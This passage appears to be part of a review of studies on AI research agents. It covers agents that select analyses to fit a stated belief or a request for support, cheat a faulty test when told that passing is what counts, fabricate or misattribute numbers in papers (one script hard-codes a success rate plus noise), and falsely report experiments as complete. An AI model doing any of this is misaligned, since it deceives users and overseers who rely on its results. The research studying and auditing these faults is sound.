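False positives can come from trying many analyses or from accepting weak evidence, and Liu's experiments do not separate these two causes. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of trying many analyses by holding the standard of evidence fixed. The researchers took records of products, advertisements, racing drivers and beer reviewers from real databases and randomly assigned each one to a control group or to a treatment that did nothing. A language model then had ten rounds to decide which past records to adjust for, and it saw the estimated effect and p-value each time. At the end it told an imaginary product team whether the effect was significant.

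Eleven models each analysed 240 such experiments. Their reported 95% intervals wrongly excluded zero in 11.1% of cases, compared with 7.5% for the first analysis each model proposed, before it saw any results. Searching thus increased false positives by about half. The ten analyses overlapped heavily because they all used the same outcomes and random assignment. Liu's agents could choose from eight unrelated series, which created many more chances for an accidental match.

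As a remedy, He and colleagues propose a system that splits an experiment into batches and fixes the analysis of each batch before revealing its outcomes. The system can use those outcomes to improve the analysis of later batches only. With this rule, the false-positive rate was 6.8%. When the researchers applied the analyses proposed under the rule to all the data and kept the most significant one, the rate rose again to 8.8–12.1%, depending on the model. Because the proposed analyses were the same, the lower rate under the rule evidently came from the timing.

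Unlike Liu's 5% sentence, this rule did not make the agents more conservative. In experiments with a real effect, the full system measured effects more precisely, with intervals 13% to 17% narrower than those of an unadjusted analysis. The method requires outcomes that nobody has seen and a known random assignment, which rules it out for much exploratory work on old data.

A related approach lets the agent propose findings but leaves the final judgement to a procedure it cannot alter. Qu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Propose, Don't Judge*, tested this in a simulated market where they knew which investment signals were real. Their fixed referee judged each proposal only on market outcomes that came after the agent submitted it. When a simple script made the proposals, referees that leaked information accepted 5 to 11 times as many signals below the required strength as the fixed referee did.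 Replacing the script with a language model raised the number of useful proposals but did not eliminate this difference. Liu similarly tested the agents' forecasts on the 360 hidden months. This kept false positives at or below 5%, but it detected only 25% to 28% of the strongest signals that the commercial agents had worked on.

### Choosing the wrong test

An agent can run a single analysis at a fixed threshold and still report a false effect because it chose an unsuitable method. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench to measure this kind of error, using 425 tasks from published economics and biology papers and from biostatistics teaching materials. The agent gets a hypothesis, a dataset and a description of the variables, but no hint about which test to use. It must return a p-value and decide whether to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. The answer key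 comes from rerunning the original experts' analysis.

In one task, the question is whether tumours with more mutations contain a higher proportion of cancer cells. A few extreme tumours create a strong association in a linear regression, but a test that uses only the tumours' rank order finds none. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (March 2026) noticed the extreme values but still ran the linear regression and reported a significant association.

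GPT-5.4 made the right decision in 93% of the 203 easy tasks and 58% of the 222 hard ones, which need a more specialised method or contain a planted problem such as outliers. Random guessing would give about 50%. The model both decided correctly and reported a p-value close to the experts' in only 31% of the hard tasks, so nearly half of its correct decisions on those tasks came with a p-value that was not close. Some of those p-values may come from a different but defensible method, but they would still count as errors under the scoring.

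Miao and colleagues also trained their own agent, Fisher-R1, starting from small open-weight coding models. They generated 8,642 synthetic tasks in which the true effect was absent, borderline or moderate. The model first learned to imitate worked analyses from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it mainly for matching the p-value in the answer key, with a smaller reward for the right decision. A correct analysis of a null dataset gets the same reward as a correct analysis of a real effect, so finding more effects doesn't increase the agent's reward.

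Training raised the smaller version's share of correct decisions from 61% to 87% on easy tasks and from 38% to 63% on hard ones. Much of that gain came from completing more tasks. In one pass through the benchmark, operational failures fell from 185 to 36, while errors in choosing a method fell from 50 to 29. The trained agent still failed 213 tasks by the stricter standard that includes the p-value. Of these failures, 78 came from badly specified models or study designs and 65 from poor handling of data problems. The researchers found no failures caused by arithmetic alone.

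P-Bench measures something different from Liu's simulations. Its reference answers are expert analyses rather than known facts about the world. Its accuracy scores combine false effects with missed ones, so Youden's index cannot be calculated from them. Each task contains a single hypothesis, so the benchmark does not test selection among many. It does show that an agent can produce false findings without any search or pressure to succeed.

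### Checking discoveries against random genes

Real discoveries can't be checked against known answers, but an auditor can still ask how often a random substitute for a discovery would have done as well. Kosmos, an "AI scientist" from Edison Scientific, runs repeated cycles of data analysis and literature search for up to 12 hours. In *Kosmos* (2025), its developers Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues asked experts to check 102 statements from three of its reports. The experts judged 79% of the statements accurate overall. The figure was 86% for statements from data analysis but only 58% for those that combined evidence into an interpretation.

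Academic collaborators also estimated that the number of valuable findings grew in proportion to the number of cycles, up to 20. This rate is steady, though a search of one dataset should eventually produce less. Twenty cycles may be too few to exhaust a rich dataset, or the number of findings may depend on the amount of effort rather than on what the data contains. Running Kosmos for as many cycles on shuffled data would help distinguish these explanations.

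In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) rebuilt three radiation biology hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed and compared each with thousands of random alternatives. They judged one hypothesis false, one partly supported and one uncertain.

The false one was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a gene that helps to control the response to damage. Kosmos presented this as a discovery, but in the four available cell lines the correlation was −0.40, the opposite direction from the claim. About 76% of random sets of five genes gave a correlation at least as strong. Chance alone predicts 75%, because 18 of the 24 ways to rank four cell lines give a correlation at least that strong. Even a perfect correlation would occur by chance in two of the 24 rankings, or 8% of the time, so these data could not have supported the claim at the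 5% level. It would be more accurate to call the claim unsupported than false.

The second hypothesis named two genes, OGT and CDO1, whose activity before radiation would predict how strongly breast cancer cells responded. OGT did not stand out, since 34% of random genes had a correlation at least as strong. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines, which only 0.39% of random genes matched. Nusrat and Nusrat consider this well supported, but they tested it on the same data that Kosmos had searched. Among 10,000 genes, about 39 would do as well as CDO1, so an agent that scanned them all could easily have picked one of those. Only a test on new cell lines could show that the relationship is real.

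The uncertain result was a 12-gene score meant to predict whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. In 248 patients, it ranked them by risk better than 98% of random 12-gene scores did. But 37% of random scores were associated with at least as large a difference in risk, so the particular genes may not matter much. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that the score may reflect how fast the tumour cells divide, as many other sets of genes do.

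Three hypotheses are far too few to estimate how often Kosmos is wrong. The audit is more useful as a method, because comparing a claim with random genes takes little computing time and here exposed a problem in at least part of each hypothesis.

### Explanations of networks that learned nothing

Some automated research tools produce a finding for every item they examine. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, often uses a tool called a *sparse autoencoder*. It breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each active on only a few inputs. A second language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes an explanation, such as "words about economic development". An automated score then measures how well the explanation predicts where the feature is active. This pipeline follows fixed steps, so it is simpler than a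 research agent, but it raises the same question of whether its output would look different if there were nothing to find.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the pipeline to models that had learned nothing. For each size of Pythia language model they used, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they compared the trained model with three versions whose weights were wholly or mostly random. As a further control, they fed the trained model random noise instead of words. They trained autoencoders on the layers of each version and scored explanations for 100 features from each autoencoder.

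In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The scores separated trained from random versions somewhat better in the smaller models. A high average score therefore cannot show that the pipeline has found something the model learned.

Explanations of random networks could be correct, because many of the networks' features responded to a single word, such as "papers", and the explanation only had to name it. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected of more abstract concepts, but the average score did not capture this difference. A high score on a random network is therefore a true finding about which words activate a feature, but a false positive if a researcher presents it as evidence of learned concepts.

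In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact but kept parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether researchers could use the features to edit specific facts, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. The researchers also generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, where some features were much rarer than others, all four types of autoencoder reproduced 71% of the variation in the data. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

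## Experiments that change the instructions but not the data

Liu's agents reported success more often after one encouraging sentence about earlier research. Other researchers have designed experiments around such changes, giving copies of an agent the same dataset and question and varying only the wording of the task. If the copies report different findings, the difference must come from the wording or chance.

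A language model samples its output, so two runs with identical instructions can produce different analyses. With only one run per wording, as in Fa and Culjak's vitamin D demonstration, we can't tell whether a difference comes from the wording or from chance. Even 20 runs per wording can distinguish the two only if the effect is large. If an agent supports a hypothesis in 6 of 20 runs with one wording and 10 of 20 with another, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 30 points.

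These experiments measure how much task framing alone can change an agent's reports. Users usually give an agent the same instructions for every dataset in a batch, so wording that raises its report rate can raise it on the null cases too.

### Opposing beliefs about the same data

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about four questions on which researchers disagree: the effects of immigration on support for welfare, coffee on health, social media on teenagers' mental health, and the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body mass index. For each question, they wrote two personas, each a short paragraph stating a belief from the literature. Both personas ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and neither asked for a particular result.

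Twenty agents took on each persona for each question. They ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and could see all its earlier results. It then chose one of the 100 models to report as its finding.

The agents' answers to the immigration question can be compared with people's, because 42 human teams with known views had already analysed the same survey data for a study by Borjas and Breznau. The teams tended to find what they expected, whether that was immigration reducing support for welfare or increasing it. The average estimates of these two groups differed by 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each percentage point of immigrants in the population. The agents' estimates differed by 0.020, or 72% of the human gap. The gap in statistical significance was far larger for the agents,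 with a difference in z-scores (an estimate divided by its standard error) of 5.7, compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

Beliefs also shifted the results on the other three questions. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 instead, and when they specified in advance the exact quantity every agent had to estimate.

The researchers also shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two personas still reached opposing results, with a gap of 0.008, and their estimates leaned towards the belief in their instructions. Framing can therefore push estimates in one direction even when the data contain no real relationship. The gap describes the direction and size of the estimates, so it does not give a false-positive rate.

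### How a belief becomes a result

Studies of human teams usually record only the final analysis. Miao, Pritchard and Zou had a log of every model their agents fitted, so they could trace how the results of agents with opposing personas diverged. In the first round, the results were nearly identical on all four questions. The gap widened as the agents decided what to try next based on earlier results. It widened again at the end, when the model an agent chose to report was closer to its persona's belief than its average model from the tenth round.

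The agents' notes show how this happened. Two agents fitted nearly the same simple regression and saw a similar weak negative association. The anti-immigration agent described the association as consistent. The pro-immigration agent wrote that differences between countries probably distorted it and decided to adjust for them next. Either reaction would be reasonable from an analyst who would have reacted the same way to a positive association.

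Some choices strongly affected the results. Models based on the stock of immigrants already in a country tended to give negative effects, while models based on the flow of new arrivals tended to give positive ones. Pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using flows as anti-immigration agents. Across all the choices the researchers recorded, the more a choice favoured positive results, the more the pro-immigration agents tended to use it.

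Every agent in the experiment had to fit 100 models and report one, which left a lot of room to choose a favorable result. The effect may be much smaller when a user asks for a single analysis. But an agent's run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so searches on this scale are quick and cheap.

Most of the analyses passed review. One AI agent repaired errors in the reported analyses, and another then judged whether each still had a major methodological flaw. Of the 160 analyses, 137 (86%) passed. Pass rates did not differ significantly between opposing personas, and the gaps above come only from analyses that passed. People with doctoral-level training in statistics also reviewed 40 of the reports, with three reviewers per report, and 31 (78%) passed by majority vote.

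These pass rates are weaker evidence of quality than they seem. The AI and the human majority agreed on 28 of the 40 reports, or 70%. That is about the agreement expected by chance from their pass rates, if the AI passed the same share of these 40 as of the full set. The reviewers also saw only a summary of the chosen model, so they could not tell that the agent had discarded 99 others. Miao, Pritchard and Zou propose exposing this kind of selection with the m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that an agent could have run.

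### Stating a belief and asking for support

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) used survey data from the same programme to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy, but got a different result about the effect of agents' beliefs. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each per set of instructions. One set described the agent as a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. This changed which methods the agents used but barely changed their average estimates. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, and these increases could easily be chance.

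A further condition told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code then supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from two, while Codex went only from three to five. Yet Claude Code's estimates changed little. The share that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 19% to 26%, which is within the margin of error. Taken together, its estimates showed a mostly null result, even though it usually concluded that the hypothesis was supported.

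When asked for support, Claude Code more often omitted a standard for judging the results than lowered one it had stated. With neutral instructions, it quoted a rule from its plan in ten of 20 conclusions, such as requiring a significant negative effect in at least four of six outcomes. With the request for support, it did so in only two. Twelve of the 20 plans written under that request contained no rule for reaching a verdict, and at least ten of those twelve runs ended in support. Claude Code visibly loosened its criteria in only three runs.

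Codex looks much more resistant, although the share of its estimates that were significantly positive, and so contradicted the hypothesis, fell from 16% to 5%. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the instruction did not steer its choice of models, but an agent that avoided models with inconvenient results would show the same fall. The difference is within the margin of error, so it may be due to chance.

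In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) made a larger comparison between belief in a hypothesis and a request to find support for it. Their 4,946 runs covered four models and three datasets: red cards in football, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a long-running survey of American voters. One of the five personas was neutral, and two described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible. The other two instructed the agent to look for support, one within conventional practice and one with open encouragement to p-hack.

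Calling the hypothesis plausible rather than implausible made a modest difference. But the share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the sceptical persona and the one encouraged to p-hack by 34 percentage points on the voter survey and 66 on the programming trial.

An AI auditor read the full transcript of each run, including the code and its output. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs with the neutral, plausible and implausible framings, but 53% to 57% of those with a request for support. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. The auditor probably succeeded in large part because it could see the search itself, which the reviewers in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* could not. The transcripts presumably also contained the request for support, which would have made those runs easier to spot.

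Asking an agent openly for significant results can have less effect than presenting the request as legitimate research practice. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) describe an experiment by Asher and colleagues, *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, which used data from four political science studies that had found little or no effect. Both agents gave stable estimates under ordinary pressure. When asked outright for significant results, they refused and called the request scientific misconduct. But when a different prompt presented a search through many models as a way of reporting uncertainty, both agents carried out the search, and their estimates grew, more so where the study design left more choices open. An auditor who had tried only the open request would have concluded that pressure did not affect these agents.

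### Why the results differ

The two experiments on immigration disagree most sharply. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* found that a stated belief was enough to shift the reported estimates, while Alizadeh and colleagues found no clear change in estimates or verdicts.

The two studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the models that an agent ran, whereas the other team used only the model that each agent chose to report. In that team's logs, agents given opposite beliefs began with nearly identical results and diverged later, so an average over the whole run would have hidden much of the gap. Alizadeh and colleagues also compared a belief with neutral instructions, and the difference between two opposite beliefs should be larger, perhaps double.

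Their verdicts would have shown selection at the end of a run, but 20 runs per condition are too few for a precise estimate. Claude Code's rise from 10% to 25% support has a margin of error of about 23 points either way, so the data are compatible with no effect of belief or with quite a large one.

The agents also had different amounts of freedom to choose. One team required 100 models and a single headline result. In the other experiment, Claude Code ran an average of 53 models and Codex 18, and both could base their conclusions on all of them. Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to be estimated, which removes some choices, and found only a modest effect of belief. The difference in freedom can't be the whole explanation, because the persona gap in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* remained when the quantity to be estimated was fixed.

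Balani and Panda removed the choice of analysis by giving a language model a fixed summary of statistical results and asking what the results meant. Each summary described a real effect, an apparent effect with another cause, a null result from a large study, or a null result from a study too small to settle the question. They tested each summary with four instructions, which asked for a neutral reading, an honest one, harsh criticism, or the strongest case that the results mattered. They collected 30 answers for each combination, and a second model compared every answer with the correct interpretation.

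Asking for a strong case produced almost no false positives. All 30 answers about the large null study reached the right conclusion, though 27 had a more positive tone than the data justified. The second model classified only five of all 480 answers as presenting the results too favourably. When the study was too small, all 30 answers to the same request were wrong in a surprising direction. Most said with confidence that there was no effect, although the data could not rule one out.

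Asking for harsh criticism did more damage, leading the model to cast unwarranted doubt on the real effect in 29 of 30 answers and to misread the small study in 21 of 30. Someone who asks for ruthless scepticism to avoid false positives may therefore lose most of the true findings, as Sol and Terra did under Liu's 5% rule. The test used only one set of invented results and relied on another model's judgement, but it suggests that pressure to find something is much more dangerous when an agent can search for a new analysis than when it can only describe an existing one.

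| | What the agent could choose | Effect of a stated belief | Effect of asking for support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao, Pritchard and Zou | Which 100 models to fit and which one to report | Estimates moved towards the belief | Not tested |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | The whole analysis | No clear change | Support rose from 10% to 90% for Claude Code and from 15% to 25% for Codex |
| Bertran and colleagues | The analysis, but not the quantity to estimate | Modest | Large |
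| Balani and Panda | Only how to interpret fixed results | Not tested | Almost no false positives |

The model matters too. Codex largely ignored a request that Claude Code followed in almost every run. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, found that resistance often does not improve as models become more capable. They invented price data for 50 hospitals before and after a merger that involved 18 of them, so they knew the true effect. The effect was delayed and differed between groups, which left an analyst with realistic choices. They tested fourteen models with neutral instructions and with cues about which result would be welcome.

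The models most likely to reach the right answer under neutral conditions often shifted their conclusions most in response to the cues. Allen and Peterson suggest that a capable model can find more ways to analyse the data and is better at inferring what the user hopes to hear. They also present the opposite argument, that a better analyst should find it easier to ignore irrelevant hints. The pattern could arise partly because a model that is usually wrong under neutral conditions has few correct conclusions to abandon.

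Their result shows that choosing a stronger model won't necessarily solve the problem, but not that stronger models are always worse. The studies used different models at different settings, and companies have since replaced most of those models. Someone who relies on a current agent would need to test that agent with several wordings of the instructions.

### When copies of one model agree

Researchers sometimes run an agent many times and treat agreement between the runs as a sign that the result is solid. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, show why this can mislead. They repeated a study in which 164 human teams tested six hypotheses on 720 million trades in European stock-index futures. They replaced the teams with 158 runs of GPT-5.2, which wrote analysis code from the same instructions and a description of the data.

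One hypothesis concerned clients' share of trading volume. In at least 80% of the AI runs, the estimated change was about −3.7% a year. The middle 80% of the human estimates ranged from −3.8% to −0.1%. A user who saw only the AI runs might conclude that the data supported only one answer.

The runs produced similar results because they used the same methods. For trends over time, GPT-5.2 mostly fitted a straight line to the raw levels, while human teams also used average percentage changes and other methods. It almost never used daily data, though many teams did, and it rarely excluded the opening and closing periods or dealt with outliers. Three other OpenAI models chose broadly similar analyses, so a second opinion from a related model may not be independent.

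The middle 80% of estimates spanned a narrower range for the AI runs than for the human teams on five of the six hypotheses, but the middle half did so on only three. On a question about the types of order that clients used, the AI estimates were far more scattered than the human ones. Much of that scatter disappeared when the researchers recalculated each estimate from a standard list of analytical choices, so that part probably came from details of the code that the list did not cover.

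The human estimates are not a benchmark for truth either. Huang and colleagues call a departure from the human results an AI error, but they accept that some human choices were questionable and that the AI may have been right to avoid them. Some human estimates were also absurdly large. The AI results agree closely with one another, but this doesn't show whether they are better or worse than the human ones, because 158 runs that make the same choices amount to only one test of those choices.

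Other agents vary more. Ciprian's *150 Claude Code Agents Got the Same Data. They Produced Different Results* reports that in a similar experiment by Gao and Xiao, Claude Code agents reached substantially different results from identical data and instructions. Alizadeh and colleagues found a similar contrast between agents on the immigration data, where a typical pair of models from Codex shared 70% of the choices that either used, compared with about 45% for pairs from Claude Code or from human teams. Uniform results may therefore reflect an agent's habits, and varied results do not show that the agent is responding to the data.

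### When the instructions say what will be accepted

Agents can also produce similar results because their instructions define success for them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, studied this with programming problems that each had one faulty test. Agents could stay honest by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault. They cheated if they broke the instructions and wrote code to pass the faulty test. Cheating here breaks a rule rather than producing a false scientific finding, but it has a similar effect on the record because it shows a success where there was none.

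Agents that worked alone cheated in 7% of cases. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 or 16, with a shared file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and marked it as accepted or rejected. In the first round the file was empty, so the agents had no examples to copy, yet 133 of 408 (33%) cheated.

The difference came from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence and an empty file to agents working alone on the same problems, 30 of 68 cheated. Many agents broke the rule to meet the standard of success that the sentence set. Agents given such a sentence could report success at a high, steady rate on problems they have not solved, and their agreement would not be evidence that the work is sound.

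## Audits of papers written by AI agents

An auditor of a finished paper traces its numbers back to the code, logs and result files behind them. The experiments on instructions show how an agent's report can change while the data stay the same. Audits can show how often such faults appear in finished papers, if the faults leave evidence in the files.

Inventing results, reporting only selected results, and attributing a real number to the wrong experiment leave different traces. A reader who has only the paper can seldom tell which of these has happened, or whether any has.

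### Invented results

The best-known early figure comes from MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark in which agents propose a machine-learning idea, test it and write a full paper. As Alfaqeeh and colleagues note, MLR-Bench reported fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. That figure is now mainly of historical interest because companies have since replaced the models involved. It also combines fabricated results with invalid ones, so it does not show how many the agents made up.

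*FABSCORE*, a later paper by some of the same researchers (Chen, Zhao and colleagues), describes a tool that checks each reported number separately. A coding agent first lists every numerical result in a paper's tables and results sections, along with the label of each figure. It then reads the code and any saved logs. If these show whether a claim is right, the agent gives its verdict. Otherwise it runs the relevant experiment and compares the output with the paper.

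FabScore marks each claim as verified, unverifiable or fabricated, and distinguishes three kinds of fabrication. In *data fabrication*, the code used different data from the data named in the paper. In *experiment fabrication*, the code ran a different procedure from the one described. In *result fabrication*, the number in the paper differs from the one the code produced.

One paper in the study reported a success rate of 85.5%, plus or minus 4.5 points, where success meant reaching a goal within a limited number of steps. The evaluation script did not measure this. It set the success rate at 0.85 and added random noise, which made the numbers look like real measurements. A script like that gives about the same answer for any method and any data, so it produces a flat report rate.

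Chen and colleagues applied FabScore to 144 papers that came with code. The papers were from three automated systems (AI Scientist, MLR-Agent and FARS) and from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers whose main authors were AI systems.

| | Claims checked | Fabricated | Unverifiable | Papers with at least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 1,271 | 13.9% | 3.6% | 43% |
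| MLR-Agent (2025) | 530 | 50.9% | 7.4% | 50% |
| Agents4Science (2025), accepted | 2,438 | 11.7% | 68.5% | 59% |
| Agents4Science (2025), rejected | 1,387 | 53.6% | 16.5% | 81% |
| FARS (2026) | 1,352 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 10% |

Overall, FabScore classified 21.2% of the 6,978 claims as fabricated, verified half, and could not settle the rest. The accepted conference papers seem to have far fewer fabricated claims than the rejected ones, but FabScore reached no verdict on two thirds of the accepted papers' claims. Among the claims it could settle, it classified 37% as fabricated in accepted papers and 64% in rejected ones.

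FARS did much better than the other systems, with about five fabricated claims in three of its 30 papers. Chen and colleagues suggest that its stronger models and division of work among several agents may explain this. The comparison cannot test that explanation, because the systems also differ in age, tasks and starting code. Human reviewers also flagged integrity problems in FARS papers, so a low rate of fabricated numbers does not mean that the papers have no other faults.

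FabScore's definition of fabrication covers much more than invention. A language model sorted the fabricated claims by cause. In 45% of the experiment fabrications, fixed or simulated values replaced part of the experiment, and in 65% of the data fabrications, synthetic data replaced the real data. Together these make up roughly 590 claims, or 40% of all fabrications and 8% of all claims. Most of the others involved wrong formulas, steps that differed from their description, or numbers that did not match the logs. A wrong formula is an error, and calling it fabrication suggests an intent that cannot be inferred from the code.

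To test FabScore, six AI researchers examined its accusations in 30 of the papers, with two people checking each accusation. They confirmed 142 of 144, a precision of 98.6%. They could see FabScore's verdict and explanation, which may have made them more likely to agree.

High precision doesn't measure how many fabrications the tool misses, and nobody searched the papers by hand to count them. But the researchers also ran the procedure with Codex instead of Claude Code, which produced the main results. On the same 30 papers, Codex reported 337 fabrications, and people confirmed 270 of them. If both agents divided the papers into claims the same way, Claude Code found 142 of at least 270 fabrications, or at most 53%. The rates in the table may therefore be well below the true ones.

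Reviewers who rely on the text of a paper miss most fabricated claims. FabScore found 1,027 fabricated claims in the Agents4Science papers, and the conference's AI reviewers had raised concerns about 142 of them, or 14%. The reviewers caught about half of the data fabrications but only a tenth of the experiment fabrications. Most of the 49 reviews that caught a fabrication did so by noticing a contradiction within the paper, and only about two did so by noticing a mismatch with the code.

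Auditors can also expose substituted data by setting a task with a known maximum score. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, invented a task in which a program must learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. They reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. A program that learned the rule perfectly would score 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would mean something had gone wrong.

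The researchers gave this task to Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a project from idea to finished paper. In four of its 20 runs, AI Scientist v2 reported accuracy between 97% and 100%. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or its own synthetic data, rather than training on the test answers. Its papers did not always mention the replacement.

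Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and did not disclose it in either paper. However, one of those runs scored below the maximum and the other only one point above it. Comparing scores with a known maximum therefore reveals substitutes only when they are much easier than the original task, and finding the others requires reading the code.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

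More recent agents seem to invent results less often, at least when they start with working code and data. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to 15 papers. The scientists also set the conditions for a successful follow-up. Nine agents received the original papers, code and data, along with rules of conduct for their work, and had no time limit.

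Every agent wrote a paper on every problem, for a total of 135. None met all the conditions, and only 21 passed the integrity check. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed, as did six of GPT-5.6 Sol's and four of Claude Opus 5.5's. None of the other six agents' papers passed. A count of papers would have shown steady output from every agent, even though the agents differed greatly in reliability.

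A paper fails the integrity check if it fails a single item. If passing required only 90% of the items, 31 papers would have passed instead of 21. Of the 114 papers that failed, 90 described something different from what the code did, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Many papers had more than one of these faults. Only two presented hard-coded values as computed results.

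Alfaqeeh and colleagues give examples from the judge's notes of papers that claimed uncompleted work. Most of these claims exaggerated real work rather than inventing it. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another claimed ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

Poor checking can lead an agent to make false claims without any decision to deceive. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four groups of methods at two settings, but its launch script included only one setting for them. The agent then wrote a program to check that everything had run, and based it on the launch script instead of the original plan. The program reported that all 41 experiments were complete, although four planned ones had never started. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 projects and found overly lenient checking of this general kind in 58.

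Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims from papers in this benchmark. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, leaving 211. The files supported 158 of these. Another 47 were misattributed, meaning that the number appeared in the files only as the result of something else, and six did not appear at all. Misattributed numbers therefore make up 89% of the unsupported ones in the raw sample. The share falls to about four in five when the researchers reweight the sample, which deliberately included many claims that seemed well supported.

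Some papers gave the result of a single run as an average over several, or credited the new method with a score that belonged to the baseline. One paper reported that a method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57, but in the files, 1.57 was the time in seconds that one step took. Some of the six numbers with no source came from earlier publications, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them, so it is unclear whether the agent invented any of them.

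Searching the files for each number would miss this fault, because a misattributed number is there to find. In the samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled, such a search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported claims. They therefore built a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the words attached to it in a result file. If *C* is the set of words in the paper and *E* the set in the file, the score is:

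|*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|)

The numerator counts the words the two sets share, and the denominator lowers the score when the file entry has a long, generic description. One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the files contained the value 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", so the shared words gave a high score. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which occurred 24 times in the files. The best match was a configuration setting that shared few words with the sentence, so the checker did not certify the claim.

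A high score can still arise by chance in files full of similar numbers. As a negative control for each claim, the checker therefore repeats the search with ten *decoys*, which are false values made by slightly changing the last digits of the real number. It certifies a number only if its score reaches a set threshold and beats the scores of all ten decoys.

The checker certified 85 of the 211 claims, and people judged 78 of those (92%) to be correctly sourced. However, it certifies only about a third of the correctly sourced numbers. Most uncertified claims are correctly sourced, so an auditor should treat them as unchecked, not as false. A language model given the same evidence accepted nearly all the correctly sourced numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. Among claims that the researchers had not used for tuning, both methods accepted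 52, of which 51 were correctly sourced.

Across 99 of the benchmark's papers, the checker certified on average 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra and 63% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% of those from each of the other agents. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14%, although the official judge had rated its integrity about as highly as Sol's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the judge looked mainly at a few headline numbers, which Opus reported correctly, while many of its other numbers were hard to trace. They did not label enough of Opus's claims to test this hypothesis.

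Misattributed numbers are simpler to prevent than invented ones. If an agent inserts each number into the paper directly from a labelled result file, it has far fewer chances to copy the wrong one. It could still run a poor experiment or choose a flattering one.

### How far the verdict depends on the judge

The figure of 21 passes comes from one AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, which graded every paper four times. It was also the model behind the agent with the most passes, so it graded its own work. All four gradings agreed on 90% of the items, but the judge could have made the same mistake each time.

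To see how much the choice of judge matters, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and criteria. The official judge had passed six of them, and Opus passed 12. Opus passed seven papers that the official judge had failed, and failed one that the official judge had passed. If neither judge were more lenient overall, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The difference is clearer in the share of items failed per paper, which was 5.4 percentage points lower with Opus (p = 0.014).

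Compared with the official judge, Opus was most lenient towards agents from Anthropic, its own developer. Its failure rate was 8.6 points lower than the official judge's for Anthropic's agents, 3.8 points lower for the open-weight agents and 2.2 points lower for OpenAI's. This could reflect favouritism by either judge, but the differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance. Both judges ranked the groups in the same order, with OpenAI's agents first and the open-weight agents last.

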